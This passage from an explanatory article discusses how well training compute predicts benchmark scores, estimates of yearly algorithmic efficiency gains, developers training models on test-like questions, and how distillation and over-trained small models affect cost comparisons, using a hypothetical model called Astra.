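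AI companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret, so outsiders can't do this sum for Astra with any confidence.

### Why computing alone predicts scores poorly

In December 2026 Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the statement to Sam McCandlish, one of the company's co-founders, while Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes it to Kaplan. At the invented prices above, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $139 million. McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate Claude's training compute, and that much of the recent gain in capabilities came from better algorithms, not just more computing, though he still considers computing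 an important foundation for AI development.

The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread. One reply points out that "most" does not rule out the possibility that the largest models, such as Claude Fable, used more.

Data from other companies also show that training compute is a rough guide to a model's score. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using each model's estimated training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. They worked out how much of the variation in scores was associated with training compute, release date and developer.

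Training compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45% among those from major developers. Ten times as much compute would typically raise a score from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%. But even after adjustment for date and developer, models near the bottom of the efficiency range needed 41 times as much compute to match those near the top. Two models with the same training compute could therefore score 50% and 78%.

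Some of that spread probably comes from better data and more careful training, and some may come from training models for particular kinds of problems. On the hardest MATH problems the spread was 186-fold, and Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers had deliberately trained for mathematics.

### How fast training becomes more efficient

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching the capability of the hypothetical $12.5 million run would cost about $2.1 million a year later and $350,000 the year after that.

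They began by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, much like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The next step was to separate better algorithms from more computing, using this equation:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra computing, and b stands for the quality of its algorithms and data. To find k, they needed models that differed in size but not in method. Only three families had enough data, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, all from Meta and with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain in efficiency was:

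exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate's weakest part is k. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives a fourfold gain, while LLaMA 3.1 gives about 20-fold, and Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. Their full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. "About six" is a reasonable central guess, but twelve models from one company aren't enough to confirm it.

Other estimates vary almost as much. *The Closing Window* (2026) quotes figures from threefold to 60-fold a year, but they don't all measure the same thing. The low figure comes from pretraining alone, while the high one tracks the cheapest model to match a score another model had already reached, which is easier than reaching it first.

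Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, a larger share than McCandlish does. In their data, algorithmic progress shared by all developers between early 2023 and late 2024 had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in computing, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. Over the whole period, the computing used for the top-scoring models grew about 5,000-fold.

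Their yearly gain is close to Ho's. The disagreement is mostly about the 5,000, and there are good reasons to doubt that it measures the true frontier. The best early model in their data is Llama 2 70B, although GPT-4 was already out, so the starting point is too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would have grown only about 13-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, and computing would account for 56% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale instead of 80–90%. Their data also end in March 2025, before most of the progress from reinforcement learning.

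Splitting the credit may not be possible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained small models with and without well-known improvements. Most improvements saved less than half of the computing. The savings also overlapped, so the changes they tested gave a combined gain of 7.9-fold, rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

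The biggest single gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The gain grew with scale. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing to reach an easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. A developer with little computing would have gained much less from the switch, so some apparent algorithmic progress happened only because companies kept building bigger models.

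On either view, a high benchmark score is weak evidence that a model had a large training run, and such a run doesn't guarantee a high score.

### Practising for the test

A developer can raise a model's score by training it on questions of the same kind as the test's, such as thousands of four-option science problems from other sources. The method requires no extra computing and no leaked test questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this "training on the test task".

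The experiment, first released in 2024, used 56 downloadable models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. It compared models released before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe this kind of practice in their reports. At equal training compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

Every model then trained on the same material for each test, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, which left the two groups within half a point of each other on both tests.

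To check the explanation, the team gave the practice to one copy of each older model and left the other copy as it was. The practised copies scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K, about the same as the newer models' lead. This lead disappeared when the team gave both copies further practice.

Changing the format of a test gave the clearest evidence about what the models had learned. The usual way to score ARC, a school science test, is to measure the probability a model assigns to each possible answer, without showing it the list of options. Newer models had almost no lead on that version. When the team presented the same questions with options A to D, the newer models led by 12 points. They were better at multiple choice but hadn't learned more school science than the older models. Memorised questions can't explain the gap, since the questions were the same in both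 versions.

The pattern on GPQA was the same but smaller. The newer models led by 1.4 points before the practice and 0.2 after it, a difference that could easily be chance. But all of these models scored close to the level of guessing on GPQA, so there was little room for a gap. On MMLU-Pro and the hardest MATH problems, the lead shrank but didn't disappear. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think this is because their practice questions matched those tests poorly. When they cut MMLU-Pro from ten options to four, the remaining lead was no longer statistically significant. The newer models may also really have been a little better.

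None of the 56 models was a reasoning model like o1 or Astra, so the experiment can't show how much of Astra's score comes from practice. The closest later evidence is the trial in which Olmo 3 was trained on paraphrased MuSR questions. Its score rose by about 20 points, including on the half of the test left out of training. Zhu's finding that newer models behave differently on GPQA Diamond is as consistent with practice as with a leak.

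Reinforcement learning could make the effect larger. It often rewards answers to science problems the same way GPQA scores them, with one point for matching the answer key and none for the reasoning.

### Cheating or learning

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that testers should give every model the same practice before comparing them, because outsiders can't detect practice and a ban would fail. Such practice is similar to students working through past papers before an exam, and the researchers don't consider it cheating. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave some runners an advantage. The organisers didn't ban it, and other athletes took it up.

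This is a good way to compare two downloadable models. It is less useful to a customer, who buys the model as it is and doesn't care whether a rival could have matched it with an extra week of training. Outsiders also can't use it on Astra unless OpenAI lets them train the model.

Whether practice is a problem depends on what the score is used to show. If Astra's 96.3% is used only to show how well it answers hard multiple-choice science questions, practice is a good way to earn it. But calling Astra "PhD-level" implies that it can do other work too. Practice makes the score weaker evidence of that if it improves the score more than it improves the ability to do the other work.

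In the ARC example, practice taught almost nothing beyond the test. Practising long derivations is different, because a model that learns to check units, try limiting cases and recheck its algebra has learned physics it can use elsewhere, even if a developer chose the exercises with GPQA in mind. Astra's 98% on TheoPhysEval's unpublished problems suggests that much of its skill does carry over, at least within physics. Its failure to treat its own setup as a possible source of error in Epoch's staff trial suggests that such practice does not automatically teach a scientist's other habits.

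Unlike the models, GPQA's human experts hadn't practiced on thousands of similar questions, though writing questions for the collection may have helped them a little. Giving experts a few practice sessions before measuring a new human baseline would be an inexpensive way to find out whether practice matters.

### What a distilled model leaves off the bill

In distillation, a large model, the teacher, writes worked solutions to many problems, and a small model, the student, learns from them. The developer may first discard solutions with wrong final answers. The student then trains on the remaining solutions by predicting the teacher's text token by token, as in pretraining. It has thousands of examples to imitate, so it doesn't have to discover a good method by trial and error.

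Suppose the teacher is the hypothetical model that cost $12.5 million to pretrain, and the student has a tenth as many active parameters. Pretraining the student on the same 15 trillion tokens would cost $1.25 million. Using the teacher to generate a million solutions of 10,000 tokens each would cost about $2,800 in computing on the same assumptions, and training the student on them would cost less than $1,000. Real costs would be higher, because chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training on it, but the solutions would still be a tiny part of the total.

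Training the student therefore costs about $1.25 million, or 0.13 cents a question over a billion questions. Someone without a teacher model would have to train that too, for a total of about $13.75 million, or 1.4 cents a question, which is 11 times as much.

It wouldn't be fair, however, to count all the computing used to train the teacher toward one student. The teacher's owner may also sell access to it, and may use it to train ten students instead of one. A company that already owns the teacher can reasonably ignore that earlier computing when it decides whether to make a student, but a competitor or a government that wants to know what it takes to reach a certain score from scratch has to include it.

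Ho and colleagues' efficiency estimate excludes models they knew were distilled, because counting only the student model's computing would make its algorithms look far better than they are. Mertens and colleagues included such models, and they list teacher models among the possible sources of a company's "secret sauce". In their data, the computing that major developers needed for a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, but some of that fall may reflect computing that had moved to teacher models.

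A developer can also make answers cheaper by training a small model for longer than would be efficient if training were the only cost. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B. The formula gives similar training compute for both:

Llama 2 70B: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³

Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

But the smaller model needs only about a ninth of the computing for each token it writes. Such a saving usually takes more extra training than it did here. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that producing answers with a tenth of the computing takes between ten and a hundred times as much training compute. The extra training is worthwhile for a model that will answer billions of questions, but wasteful for one that will answer a few thousand.

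GPT-5.6 Luna's price for an answer at the 75% level on GPQA Diamond is $0.0004. At that price, OpenAI would have to sell about 31 billion answers to earn $12.5 million, even if answering cost it nothing.
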